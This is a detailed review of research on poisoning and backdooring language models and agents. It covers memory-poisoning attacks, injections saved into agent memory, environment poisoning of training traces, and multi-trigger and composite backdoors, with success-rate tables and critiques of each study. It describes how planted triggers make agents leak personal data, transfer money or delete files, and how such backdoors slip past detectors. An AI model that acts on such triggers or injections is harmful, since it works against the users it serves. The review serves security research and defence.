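Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on three agents, which handled hospital records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions and 76.8% of victims' later questions produced the false reasoning. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records, MIMIC-III, to 98.9% for a shopping agent based on GPT-4o.

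### How much honest memory gets in the way

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argue that these rates came from idealised conditions, with few honest records in the memory. They repeated the attack on a hospital agent with an empty memory, then with six earlier records. Four were general medical questions, and two were correctly answered questions about the patient the attack targeted.

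| Earlier records | Records retrieved per question | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

The last two rows used four attack questions instead of two, which had no significant effect while the agent still retrieved three records. Sunil and colleagues attribute the drop to how the agent chose its examples. A plain question about patient A doesn't mention patient B, so it resembled the honest records about A more than the planted ones, which mentioned both. When the agent retrieved more records, it retrieved planted ones again. Ten records were enough to include all six honest and four planted ones, yet the attack still succeeded less often than with an empty memory, so the correct examples seem to have helped even when the agent also retrieved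 the false ones.

Dong and colleagues also tested fuller memories by increasing the number of other users' questions from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on a second set of hospital records and in the online shop. However, the extra questions were unrelated to the patient or product under attack. Sunil and colleagues' result suggests that genuine records about the same patient are a much stronger obstacle, because they compete directly with the false ones.

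Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients, with two to four attack questions, while Dong and colleagues used 15 for each pair and repeated each one with progressively shorter claims. Sunil and colleagues also matched questions by spelling, whereas the original experiment mostly matched them by meaning. They expect the attack to be very difficult in a real hospital with millions of records. That seems plausible for a patient with a long history, but a newly admitted patient might have no genuine records for the agent to retrieve instead of the false ones.

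### When an injection enters memory

An attacker can also poison an agent's memory through an indirect prompt injection. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the false preference and forward every later invoice, even after the email has left its context.

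Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 155 task sequences to measure this effect. The attacker only adds text to a single tool result. After each session, the memory system updates its records based on what happened, and before the next session it retrieves whatever seems relevant. They tested five memory systems, which store information in forms such as extracted facts, linked notes and graphs. All five were susceptible, but to very different degrees. Adapting the text to a particular memory system increased the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

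The benchmark distinguishes persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original poisoned record, from propagation, in which it retrieves new or rewritten records that also contain the poison. Propagation can occur when an agent acts on a false preference and then saves an account of what it did. Deleting the original record then doesn't remove the false preference, because other records also contain it.

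Planting a false memory is easier than making it affect later behaviour. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that attackers planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Separate tests measured the whole attack, from planting the memory to changing the agent's actions. These attacks succeeded 3% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, when the later request was related to the false memory, and at most 5% of the time when it was unrelated. False memories worked best when they looked like useful background, such as a preference or a requirement of the task.

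Realistic memory systems also impose conditions that early attacks did not have to meet. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises one attack because it required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. *MemPoison* (2026) likewise criticises simplifying assumptions and designs an attack for agents that store only selected information.

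### How a trigger spreads through an agent's work

Even within a single task, text from one step can influence later ones. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, divide an agent's work into planning, memory and tool use. At step t, these produce a plan pₜ, retrieved text mₜ and a tool result oₜ, which the software adds to the context xₜ:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ ∪ {pₜ, mₜ, oₜ}

Each step an agent takes adds to the context for the next one, so a poisoned memory can change the next plan, and a false tool result can change what the agent looks up afterwards. A driving agent's actions also change the situation on the road, so a small error at one step can lead to a larger one later.

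Feng and colleagues tested seven existing attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites and drive. They averaged the attack success rates by the stage at which the trigger entered, excluding the web agent.

| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58% | 77.97% | 60.28% |
| Claude | 10.43% | 54.82% | 23.07% |
| Gemini | 39.49% | 75.39% | 48.98% |
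| Qwen | 35.41% | 55.45% | 54.45% |
| DeepSeek | 27.84% | 38.91% | 42.20% |

Memory attacks succeeded most often in every model family except DeepSeek. The paper's abstract describes the GPT figures as rates of "trigger persistence", but they are the average attack success rates in this table. They measure how often the payload appeared, not how many steps the trigger's influence lasted.

Most of these attacks are also not backdoors in the sense of a link stored in the model's weights. Feng and colleagues call all seven backdoor attacks and don't say which change the weights. Only BadAgent, which Wang and colleagues created in 2024 by fine-tuning, clearly does so in its original form. The benchmark tests BadAgent only on open models, whose weights anyone can alter. It also tests the other six on closed commercial models, where an outsider can change the prompt, the memory or the tool results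 but not the weights. The GPT figures therefore show how vulnerable an unaltered model can be to corrupted input.

BadAgent succeeded in only 7% to 27% of tests in this benchmark, compared with at least 85% in the original experiments. Feng and colleagues describe all their attacks as changes to one component of a running agent and report no fine-tuning, so their version of BadAgent may differ from the original. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how well a backdoor in the weights works.

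### Who supplies the trigger?

Some attacks require both poisoned training and a later change to the agent's input. With a rare trigger, such as Hu and colleagues' row of punctuation marks, the attacker still has to plant the string where the agent will read it, which requires the same access as an indirect prompt injection.

If the trigger is something users ordinarily supply, such as a file path, the attacker doesn't have to insert it at run time. The attacker can stop after poisoning the training data, but can't choose when the payload appears.

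Planted triggers and prompt injections also differ in what their text contains. An injection has to persuade or instruct the agent, so an inspector can read what it asks for. A trigger can be a meaningless string or a routine privacy notice, because the agent learned what to do during training. An inspector can try to tell the two apart by giving the same text to a similar agent with clean weights. If the clean agent ignores the text and the suspect agent leaks data, the cause is probably in the suspect agent's weights. This test is less conclusive when the trigger is itself an injection, as it was in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments with environment poisoning.

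### Environment poisoning

In environment poisoning, the attacker plants an injection in a website or tool that a teacher model uses while collecting traces. If the teacher follows the injected instructions, its mistake becomes a training example, and the student model learns to repeat it.

Boisvert and colleagues write the altered observation as

o† = (o, t, j)

where o is the normal content, t the trigger and j the injected instructions. The attacker chooses j so that the teacher is likely to take the harmful action a†. The pair (o†, a†) then enters the training data without anyone deliberately adding it. In the experiments, the injected instructions also served as the trigger, so t and j were the same text.

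In τ-Bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, the attacker controlled one of the tools. Its output included instructions to send the customer's personal details to an outside server, presented as a compliance requirement. In WebArena, the web benchmark, the attacker used the hidden notice about registering a goal. The poisoned web traces had to pass the developer's quality checks. Separate copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explored websites, described the goal each trace seemed to pursue, and scored whether the trace made sense. Only high-scoring traces entered the training data, but 1,242 poisoned samples still got through.

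The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller student model on each dataset and showed it the same injection that had misled the teacher.

| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
| Poisoned training samples | 200 of 4,000 (5%) | 1,242 of about 54,000 (2.3%) |
| Injection succeeded before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Injection succeeded after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
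| Task success before fine-tuning | 22.61% | 0.60% |
| Task success after fine-tuning | 43.77% | 16.27% |

Fine-tuning a student model on traces in which another agent, the teacher, followed an injection therefore made the student much more likely to follow that injection. An attack that originally worked on a minority of attempts became almost certain to work. It also no longer depended on the teacher, because the behavior was now in the student's weights and would be present wherever the developer deployed the student.

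Boisvert and colleagues compare each poisoned agent with the same model before any fine-tuning, so the rise in task success doesn't mean that poisoning improved the agents. For τ-Bench, they also report that an agent fine-tuned on clean traces completed 41.74% of tasks, compared with 43.77% for the poisoned agent. The uncertainty on each figure is larger than the difference between them.

The rise in the injection's success has a similar problem. Before fine-tuning, the web agent completed fewer than one task in a hundred, so some injections may have failed because the model couldn't carry out the requested action. Training on clean traces might have fixed that and made the injection more successful too. Boisvert and colleagues don't report how often an agent fine-tuned only on clean traces obeys the same injection, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the poisoned traces.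 Better tool use alone less easily explains the increase to 100% on τ-Bench, where the untuned model was already fairly capable.

The experiments also tested the students only on the injection that appeared in their training data. They don't show whether the students became more open to injections with different wording or purposes, or whether a harmless-looking trigger would work without the instructions. If it did, the attacker could use an obvious injection on the teacher and then trigger the finished agent with innocent-looking text alone.

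## What happens when one model is given several triggers?

Most backdoors described so far have one trigger and one payload. An attacker can also put several triggers in the same model. Researchers use similar names for quite different multi-trigger designs.

### Either trigger, both triggers, or a payload for each

Suppose the poisoned shopping agent has two triggers, t₁ and t₂, each a short phrase on a product page. If each phrase works alone, the agent leaks the customer's address when

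t₁ is in o or t₂ is in o.

If the phrases are the two parts of a composite trigger, the agent leaks the address only when

t₁ is in o and t₂ is in o.

*LoRAScan* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in add-on weights for language models, makes this distinction between multi-trigger and composite-trigger attacks. The phrases can also have different payloads. One might make the agent leak the address, while the other makes it buy a particular brand.

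Triggers that each work alone give the attacker a backup. If a filter removes one phrase, or a developer discovers it and trains the agent to ignore it, the other may still work. They also reach more people, because users who never come across one phrase may come across another. The drawback is that they set off the payload by accident more often. Suppose each phrase turns up by chance on 1% of product pages, independently of the other. If the agent reads 10,000 pages a day, two triggers that work alone will set off the payload about 200 times, and a composite trigger about once.

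A composite trigger is harder to discover by accident, but the attacker has to get every part into the agent's input at the same time. With separate payloads, the attacker can wait until the agent is deployed to choose what it should do. But each payload needs its own poisoned examples, and the model has to learn which trigger goes with which action.

### Ten triggers in one image classifier

Researchers first studied these combinations mainly in image classifiers. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, took ten triggers from earlier attacks, including a single altered pixel, a small checkerboard, a faint pattern over the whole picture and a slight warping of the image. They combined them in three ways:

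- In parallel poisoning, each trigger goes into its own separate share of the training images, as if ten attackers had contributed to one dataset without knowing about each other.
- In sequential poisoning, the model trains on one trigger after another.
- In hybrid poisoning, the attacker blends several triggers into the same image.

They also varied the false labels. In one version, all ten triggers pointed to the same class. In another, each triggered image got the label of the next class in the list, so aeroplanes were labelled as cars and cars as birds. In the third, the target classes were random.

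The table shows attack success rates for parallel poisoning on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Each figure is an average over ten triggers and four network designs.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned images per trigger | One shared target | Next class in the list | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.50% | 88.04% | 86.40% |
| 1% | 50 | 82.93% | 38.43% | 65.67% |
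| 0.5% | 25 | 63.99% | 15.39% | 41.16% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.25% | 2.97% | 23.28% |

With enough poisoned images, several triggers could work in the same network. In one of the networks, ten triggers with a shared target succeeded 97.95% of the time on average, compared with 97.96% when each was planted in a separate network. Accuracy on clean images was almost the same, at 92.88% and 93.11%. Both tests poisoned 10% of the data, so each trigger in the shared network had only about a tenth as many examples. On larger photographs from ImageNet, four of five triggers with a shared target succeeded at least 85% of the time on average, but the fifth succeeded only 31% of the time.

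The triggers differed greatly in strength. When each trigger had only ten poisoned images and all of them shared a target, a pattern that a program computes separately for each image succeeded 90.28% of the time, while a smooth pattern succeeded 1.81% of the time. An attacker who plants ten triggers may therefore have fewer than ten reliable ones. Li and colleagues attribute the low averages in the bottom rows to weak triggers rather than to competition between triggers. Their comparison with single triggers can't test this explanation, because it used the 10% poisoning rate, at which nearly every attack works.

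The random targets do suggest some competition. The paper's formula draws a random class for each poisoned image, but no model could predict such labels, and several triggers succeeded almost every time. Each trigger therefore probably had one fixed target. With random targets, the checkerboard succeeded 51.61% of the time and an altered version of it 41.76%. With a shared target, both had reached nearly 100%. The two lower rates add up to about 93%, as one would expect if the network could hardly distinguish the patterns and sometimes gave one trigger's target to the other. Li and colleagues say only that other triggers may easily influence fixed patterns like these.

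### Overwriting and cross-activation

Sequential poisoning produced much more interference. Li and colleagues trained a network on one trigger for ten passes through the data, then on the next. The single-pixel trigger worked 91.85% of the time at first, but its success rate fell to 40.95% after training on the checkerboard and to 2.48% after a third trigger. Almost all the triggers weakened in this way, which the researchers call overwriting.

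Some triggers later recovered. The checkerboard's success rate had fallen to 45%, but it returned to 100% when the network trained on the pattern that changes with every image. Li and colleagues call this cross-activation and suspect that the two triggers contain similar arrangements of pixels. However, the paper describes sequential poisoning in two ways. In one passage, each attacker adds a trigger to the same images, and in another, each attacker uses images that nobody has poisoned yet. The difference matters because a later trigger added to the same images could spoil the earlier one's examples.

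In the hybrid test, Li and colleagues blended four triggers into each poisoned image. The complete blend succeeded at least 90% of the time, but some of its parts also worked alone. Two of these were an image filter, which reached 96.70% early in training and ended at 52.86%, and a warping trigger, which ended at 21.37%. They worked alone because no training example taught the network to ignore an incomplete blend. Mixing several triggers is therefore not enough to make a composite trigger.

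### Why detectors that look for one shortcut fail

Many detectors assume that a backdoor creates a shortcut to one class. Neural Cleanse, a widely used example, searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier choose a given class. For each class c, it looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₁ such that f(x + δ) = c for most images x

Here f is the classifier and ‖δ‖₁ is the total size of the change over all pixels. If a small trigger leads to one class, a small change is enough to reach that class, while every other class needs a larger change. The detector flags the class that needs an unusually small change.

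Li and colleagues tested four detectors on networks with ten triggers. All four performed well when the triggers shared a target, because that class still stood out. Detection scores fell by nearly 50% when the target was the next class in the list, and by about 40% when targets were random. In both cases, most or all classes were targets, so none stood out. The number of targets therefore affects these detectors more than the number of triggers does. An attacker could get the same effect from a single trigger by making its target depend on the image's true class.

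Attempts to repair the networks followed a similar pattern. One method, which switches off suspicious neurons, reduced the triggers' average success rate from 98.21% to 9.74% when they shared a target, but only from 88.33% to 79.12% when their targets were random.

Checking classes one by one requires a fixed list of classes, which a language model that writes free text or calls tools does not have.

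### A trigger in several parts

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, split a trigger between two parts of a prompt, the instruction that states the task and the input to work on. In one experiment, the task was to name the emotion in a message. The trigger was "instantly" in the instruction together with "frankly" in the message, and the payload was the answer "joy".

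If every poisoned example contained both words, the model might learn to respond to either, much as Li and colleagues' network responded to parts of a blend. Huang and colleagues therefore added "negative" samples, which contain only some of the parts and have the correct answer. For a trigger with n parts, each with a fixed place in the prompt, the number of incomplete combinations is

2ⁿ − 2

A two-part trigger has two incomplete combinations and a four-part trigger has fourteen, not counting prompts with none or all of the parts. Words can also appear in the wrong place, so the researchers used seven kinds of negative sample for their two-part text trigger, including one with the two words swapped.

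After training with 3% of the samples poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave the payload in every test with the complete trigger. Its false trigger rate was below 2.06%, and it was slightly more accurate on clean messages than an unpoisoned model. But the 3% includes only the samples that teach the payload. By default, Huang and colleagues used as many of each kind of negative sample as payload samples, which would bring the total to about 24% of the original dataset's size.

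This made no difference to their attacker, who controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model. An outside contributor would find it much harder to supply so many samples, although the negative ones would be difficult to recognise as poison because their answers are correct. Syros and colleagues also used counterexamples to make a coding agent's payload depend on both a keyword and a certain tool.

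Splitting the trigger also makes each part of the prompt look more normal. In the emotion task, putting both trigger words in the instruction raised the instruction's perplexity by about 1,601, while putting only one there raised it by about 505. A filter that checks the instruction and the input separately would therefore have a weaker signal to detect.

Tong and colleagues, in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, spread the parts of a trigger over several turns of a conversation. A filter that checks one message at a time never processes the complete trigger, but the model does because it receives the earlier messages as context. The same could happen to an agent that finds one part on a web page and another in a tool's output several steps later.

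### Triggers for different groups of users

An attacker who wants ordinary users to supply the trigger has to choose words they use. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *EmbedX* that these words differ between groups, so they propose giving a model several triggers, each suited to different users. For example, a British user who writes "lorry" won't set off a backdoor with the trigger "truck", but an American may set it off by accident.

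Training a model on one trigger word after another weakens the earlier triggers. In two Llama models, Yan and colleagues found that the original triggers' success rates fell by about 10% to 40% as they added new ones. Overwriting therefore occurs in language models as well as image classifiers.

Their own attack avoids the repeated training. A language model first converts each token into an embedding. The attacker finds an artificial embedding that leads to the payload and trains the model to respond to it. To add a trigger word, the attacker adjusts that word's embedding until it is close enough to the artificial one to have the same effect. Adding each word took about half a second, compared with minutes for methods that retrain the model.

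In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the embedding attack made each of ten everyday words, including "lorry", "truck" and "dataset", produce the payload in 98% or 99% of triggered tests, with a false trigger rate of 1%. A backdoor made by ordinary training had similar success rates, but its false trigger rate ranged from 18% to 86%, depending on the word, so users would have noticed it almost at once. The embedding attack also worked with trigger words in six languages, succeeding in at least 96% of tests.

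The attacker can use many words, but they all imitate the model's one internal trigger. The experiment shows how to make one backdoor reach more people, but not whether a model can keep several separately learned backdoors. The attacker must edit the model's embeddings directly, which someone who only contributes training data can't do.

Several trigger words can also defeat a defence that works against one. TextGuard divides the words of a text among several classifiers and takes a majority vote, so that a single trigger word corrupts only some of the votes. It reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 62% when there was one trigger word, but had no effect when there were three. Yan and colleagues explain that three words reach enough of the classifiers to change the majority vote. If so, the attacker benefits only when several of the words appear in the same text.

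### Three triggers in one language model

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can learn several independent triggers from poisoned data alone. They assumed that the attacker adds a limited number of poisoned examples to an instruction-tuning dataset and has no access to the model. The developer suspects nothing and uses no defence against poisoning.

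The experiment closely follows Wan and colleagues' 2023 work. The training data covered ten tasks with about 500 examples each. Sivapiromrat and colleagues poisoned five of these tasks, three on sentiment and two on toxic language. They inserted each trigger phrase into 150 examples, spread evenly over the five tasks, and changed each example's label to the one the attacker wanted.

In their published example, the model must decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The prompt first shows two other reviews with correct answers. The review to be judged praises a visually stunning film, but it contains the inserted name "James Bond" and is falsely labeled "negative".

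The other two triggers were "Martin King" and "Paris France". The researchers used versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights and of Gemma 2 with 2 billion, none of which had previous instruction tuning. They fine-tuned each model on each trigger alone, then on all three together, for ten passes through the data. The test tasks were classification tasks that had not appeared in training. For a text x′ containing a trigger, the model's answer was the permitted label y with the highest probability:

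ŷ = argmax P(y | x′)

An attack succeeded if this was the label the attacker wanted.

| Model and training | James Bond | Martin King | Paris France | Tom Jerry (not a trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one trigger alone | 89.45% | 90.11% | 91.67% | 19.87% |
| Llama, three together | 88.21% | 90.23% | 91.47% | 20.98% |
| Gemma, one trigger alone | 98.55% | 95.88% | 94.44% | 20.11% |
| Gemma, three together | 98.82% | 96.54% | 94.92% | 21.73% |
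| Qwen, one trigger alone | 89.05% | 90.88% | 91.18% | 18.76% |
| Qwen, three together | 89.12% | 92.33% | 90.72% | 18.37% |

Putting all three triggers in one model changed each trigger's success rate by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The results for "Tom Jerry", a control that the researchers had not trained as a trigger, show that the models hadn't learned to give the attacker's label whenever they saw an unusual pair of names.

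The control also shows that the models gave the attacker's label about 20% of the time through ordinary mistakes. The success rates include these mistakes, so they overstate the triggers' effect. If we assume that a trigger never corrects a mistake, "James Bond" changed about 85% of the answers Llama would otherwise have got right when it shared the model with other triggers, and 87% when it was alone. This correction lowers both success rates but hardly affects the comparison.

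### How far this coexistence result goes

Differences of one or two percentage points are too small to interpret. In another experiment in the same paper, a Llama model trained only on "James Bond" had a success rate of 86.76% rather than 89.45%. That gap is larger than any difference between training the triggers alone and together. The results rule out severe interference, but a mild effect could easily have gone undetected.

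The models with three triggers also had three times as much poisoned data. Each trigger's poisoned examples made up 3% of the training data, for a total of 9%. In the five poisoned tasks, about 18% of the examples (90 of every 500) had a false label. A developer who checked a sample of the sentiment data would have a good chance of finding some false labels.

The extra poisoned examples also make the comparison less fair. All three triggers taught the model to give the same false labels, so examples with one trigger may have helped it learn the others, especially if the triggers were similar. A stricter test would keep the total at 150 examples and give each trigger 50. Li and colleagues kept the total fixed when they compared one trigger with ten, so their evidence that triggers can coexist is stronger in this respect, though it comes from image classifiers.

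The triggers shared a payload, so the models also didn't have to learn which trigger went with which response. Li and colleagues' average success rate was about 12 percentage points lower with random targets than with a shared one, and two similar patterns seemed to compete with each other. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the triggers occupy separate regions of the model's internal representation. Their success rates are consistent with that, but also with three triggers that all activate one learned response.

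All three triggers were in the training data at the same time, as in parallel poisoning, so the result doesn't contradict the overwriting that Li and colleagues and Yan and colleagues found when they added triggers one after another.

Choosing between a few permitted labels is also much easier than carrying out a harmful action with a tool. Sivapiromrat and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, based on Wan and colleagues' results. But testing larger classifiers still wouldn't establish whether an agent can learn several such actions without mixing them up.

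### Several backdoors in one agent

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* studies backdoors that change an agent's actions. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights to use tools in simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. The triggers were facts about the user or the request, such as the user's city, the network address or the language of the message. The payloads included transferring money, changing a password and deleting files. When the researchers implanted one backdoor at a time, the model carried out the payload in nearly all tests with the trigger and almost never without it.

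The researchers then trained two, three or four backdoors into the same model. Of the 37 backdoors in these models, 30 worked in at least 95% of triggered tests and misfired in less than 5% of the others. An agent can therefore learn several triggers for harmful tool calls, but not as reliably as it learns one. The other seven backdoors might have missed these limits because the backdoors competed with each other, or because the researchers didn't search for the best training settings for each combination.

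The figure of 30 out of 37 combines models whose backdoors share a payload with models whose backdoors have different ones, so it can't show whether different payloads compete. A related experiment suggests that they can. The researchers trained a second backdoor into a model that already had one. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, the first trigger sometimes set off the second payload. The agent had learned to write the same phrase whenever it recognised a trigger of that type, and the later training seems to have attached the new payload to that phrase.

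Ferrag and colleagues also list DemonAgent, an attack that implants several encrypted backdoors in an agent and succeeds almost every time. That success rate is for the whole attack, so it doesn't show how the backdoors affect one another.

The Qwen3 experiments used equal numbers of poisoned and clean traces, a ratio that someone publishing a finished model can choose but a contributor to a shared dataset usually can't. Boisvert and colleagues needed 100 poisoned traces alongside 4,000 clean ones to implant a single data leak. If four separate backdoors each needed that many, the attacker would have to supply 400 poisoned traces. The total might be lower if the backdoors shared a payload or higher if they competed, but the Qwen3 experiments can't show by how much because half their traces were poisoned.

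## Why do similar triggers strengthen one another?

When Sivapiromrat and colleagues put three unrelated triggers in one model, the triggers hardly affected one another. The researchers then trained models on triggers with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses in place of words. The complete trigger phrases worked about as well as before, but parts of the phrases worked much better.

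### Comparing words as arrows

A model learns its embeddings during training. Tokens that appear in similar contexts usually end up with similar embeddings, so "Jim" should be closer to "James" than "kettle" is. Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, but two per word are enough for an example:

James = (0.8, 0.6), Jim = (0.6, 0.8), kettle = (0.8, −0.6)

Each pair of numbers describes an arrow from the centre of a graph. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows, a and b, point in the same direction:

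cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. All three arrows have length 1, so the similarity of "James" and "Jim" is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. For "James" and "kettle" it is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28.

Similarity matters for poisoning because different words share the model's weights. In Wan and colleagues' simple classifier, each phrase had its own weight, so training on one phrase couldn't change the effect of another. Suppose a classifier instead multiplies each number in a word's embedding by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights start at zero and each poisoned trigger adds its own embedding to them, the score of a word u becomes

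score(u) = cos(u, t₁) + cos(u, t₂) + …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the triggers. Training on "James" gives that word a score of 1, and it gives "Jim" a score of 0.96 although "Jim" was not in the data. Adding "Jim" as a second trigger raises the score of "James" to 1.96, while adding "kettle" raises it only to 1.28. In this classifier, a poisoned example with a similar word is worth almost as much as another one with the same word. A real language model also takes word order and context into account, so it may behave differently.

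### One trigger and its fragments

Sivapiromrat and colleagues first tested models trained with "James Bond" as the only trigger. In Llama, the full phrase succeeded 86.76% of the time, "James" alone 42.73% and "Bond" alone 40.76%. Reversing the phrase to "Bond James" made it much less effective. Variants with a similar word, such as "Jim Bond" or "James Bind", worked less often than the original but still had some effect. The model had learned something about the order of the words, but it didn't require an exact match.

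The rates for fragments overstate their effect because they include the model's ordinary mistakes, about 20%. With the same correction as before, "James" changed about 28% of the answers Llama would otherwise have got right, and the complete phrase changed about 83%.

In other experiments, the effect of a trigger fragment depended heavily on the model and the trigger. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports a three-word trigger that succeeded 99.23% of the time, while its last word alone succeeded 20.94% of the time. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tested random parts of a five-token trigger. Its payload was a fixed hostile sentence that a model would almost never write by mistake. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger produced the sentence about half the time. A Llama model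 with 8 billion weights responded most readily to three or more tokens, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. The researchers found no clear relationship between sensitivity to fragments and model size or fine-tuning method.

### Adding close and distant triggers

To find triggers similar to "James Bond", Sivapiromrat and colleagues took the 100 tokens closest to each of its two words by cosine similarity. They paired tokens from the two lists and ranked the pairs by how close their average embedding was to that of "James Bond". They then formed three groups from the pairs ranked 1 to 10, 11 to 50 and 51 to 100. The closest group includes "Jim Bar" and "John Land". They trained a separate model for each group, using "James Bond" and two triggers from that group.

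They then tested the models on "James" alone, and on the full trigger with other words inserted between "James" and "Bond".

| Model and test | Trained on "James Bond" only | With triggers ranked 1–10 | With triggers ranked 11–50 | With triggers ranked 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, "James" alone | 42.73% | 70.90% | 52.12% | 43.00% |
| Qwen, "James" alone | 43.21% | 71.73% | 51.06% | 43.58% |
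| Gemma, "James" alone | 49.86% | 80.11% | 69.52% | 53.49% |
| Llama, 20 words in between | 43.72% | 86.43% | 65.32% | 45.73% |
| Qwen, 20 words in between | 47.03% | 87.53% | 61.44% | 44.11% |
| Gemma, 20 words in between | 50.12% | 97.22% | 65.32% | 56.23% |

Close triggers made "James" much more effective in all three models, while distant ones made little difference. Of the answers Llama would otherwise have got right, "James" changed about 64% after training with close triggers, up from 28%. The second words gained less, with "Bond" alone rising from 40.76% to 51.81% in Llama. This may be because "James", "Jim" and "John" are all men's names, while "Bond", "Bar" and "Land" have less in common.

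Adding other triggers hardly changed how often the complete trigger worked. In Llama, "James Bond" succeeded 86.76% of the time when it was the only trigger, 88.16% with close triggers and 88.21% with distant ones. Similar triggers therefore strengthened one another mainly by making the backdoor work even when the phrase was incomplete or interrupted.

The researchers report no repeated runs, but a gap this large in all three models is unlikely to be due to chance. The middle group's results are less reliable. Llama and Gemma both score 65.32%, and both score 73.44% in the test with three words in between, so there may be a copying error. The comparison between close and distant triggers doesn't depend on these figures.

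### What happens when other words separate the trigger

After training on "James Bond" alone, the attack's success rate on Llama fell to 74.28% when one word separated "James" from "Bond", 50.00% with two words and 45.14% with three. With 20 words between them, it was 43.72%, about the same as for "James" by itself. When the training also included close triggers, the rate never fell below 86%.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues interpret this as a long-range link between the two words, but the words might also work separately. In the model with close triggers, "James" changed about 64% of otherwise correct answers and "Bond" about 40%. If these effects were independent, together they would change about 78% of those answers. Including ordinary mistakes, the total success rate would be about 82%, close to the 86.43% observed. For the model with one trigger, however, the same calculation predicts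 58%, while the observed rate was 43.72%, so independent effects are at best part of the explanation.

The words inserted between "James" and "Bond" may also have mattered. They were names or common nouns, including "Henry" and "Mary" in the published examples. A model that has learned to respond to "James", "Jim" and "John" might also respond to "Henry". The researchers don't report testing the inserted words without "James" and "Bond", which would show whether the inserted words contributed.

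### Does the model learn a shared region?

Sivapiromrat and colleagues attribute their results to a shared region that close triggers create in the model's internal space. The model learns to respond to anything that falls inside this region instead of memorising three phrases. Triggers that are too far apart don't form one.

The distant triggers provide the best evidence that similarity matters. The models trained with close triggers and those trained with distant triggers received the same amount of poison, three times as much as the model trained on "James Bond" alone. Only the close triggers made "James" more effective, so the amount of poison is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

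Similar triggers may still strengthen one another by supplying more poisoned examples of the same cue. In the simple classifier, training on "Jim" was almost as good as training on "James" again. The three close triggers might therefore act like 450 examples of one trigger, while the distant ones act like three separate sets of 150. Training a model on 450 examples of "James Bond" would test this. If "James" alone then succeeded about 70% of the time, the model would not need several different triggers to become more tolerant.

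The published results for close triggers cover only words that appeared in the poisoned data. A shared region should also include nearby words that did not appear there, such as "Jack". Without testing such words, the results can't show whether the model learned a general region or just six individual words. The "distant" triggers are distant only compared with the close ones. Their words came from the 100 closest tokens, out of more than 100,000 in Llama's vocabulary, and the paper gives their ranks rather than their similarities.

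Yan and colleagues' embedding attack is more direct evidence that closeness can be enough, but they edited the embeddings directly, so their experiment doesn't show that poisoned data creates a shared region. Sivapiromrat and colleagues infer the shared region for close triggers and the separate regions for unrelated ones from the models' answers, not from measurements of the models' internal activity.

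### Which variants of a trigger work?

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested more systematically how far the effect of a single trigger extends to similar text. Lelle poisoned a small Qwen model that classifies prompts as harmless or as prompt injections. The trigger, a citation to a section of an RFC (a document that describes internet standards), made the model classify injections as harmless. He then tested other citations and phrases that had not appeared in the training data.

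| Text added to the prompt | Success with 20 poisoned examples | Success with 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 53% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 26% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 20% | 90% |
| Citations of other standards with a section number | 4% | 17% |
| Random rare phrases | 1% | 3% |

The backdoor spread to almost any citation containing "RFC", but only weakly to citations of other standards with the same structure. Adding more poisoned data for one trigger also made the backdoor respond to more variants. This supports the idea that several similar triggers could work partly by supplying more examples of the same cue. Lelle did not measure the embeddings, so it is unclear whether "RFC" and the names of other standards were far apart in them.

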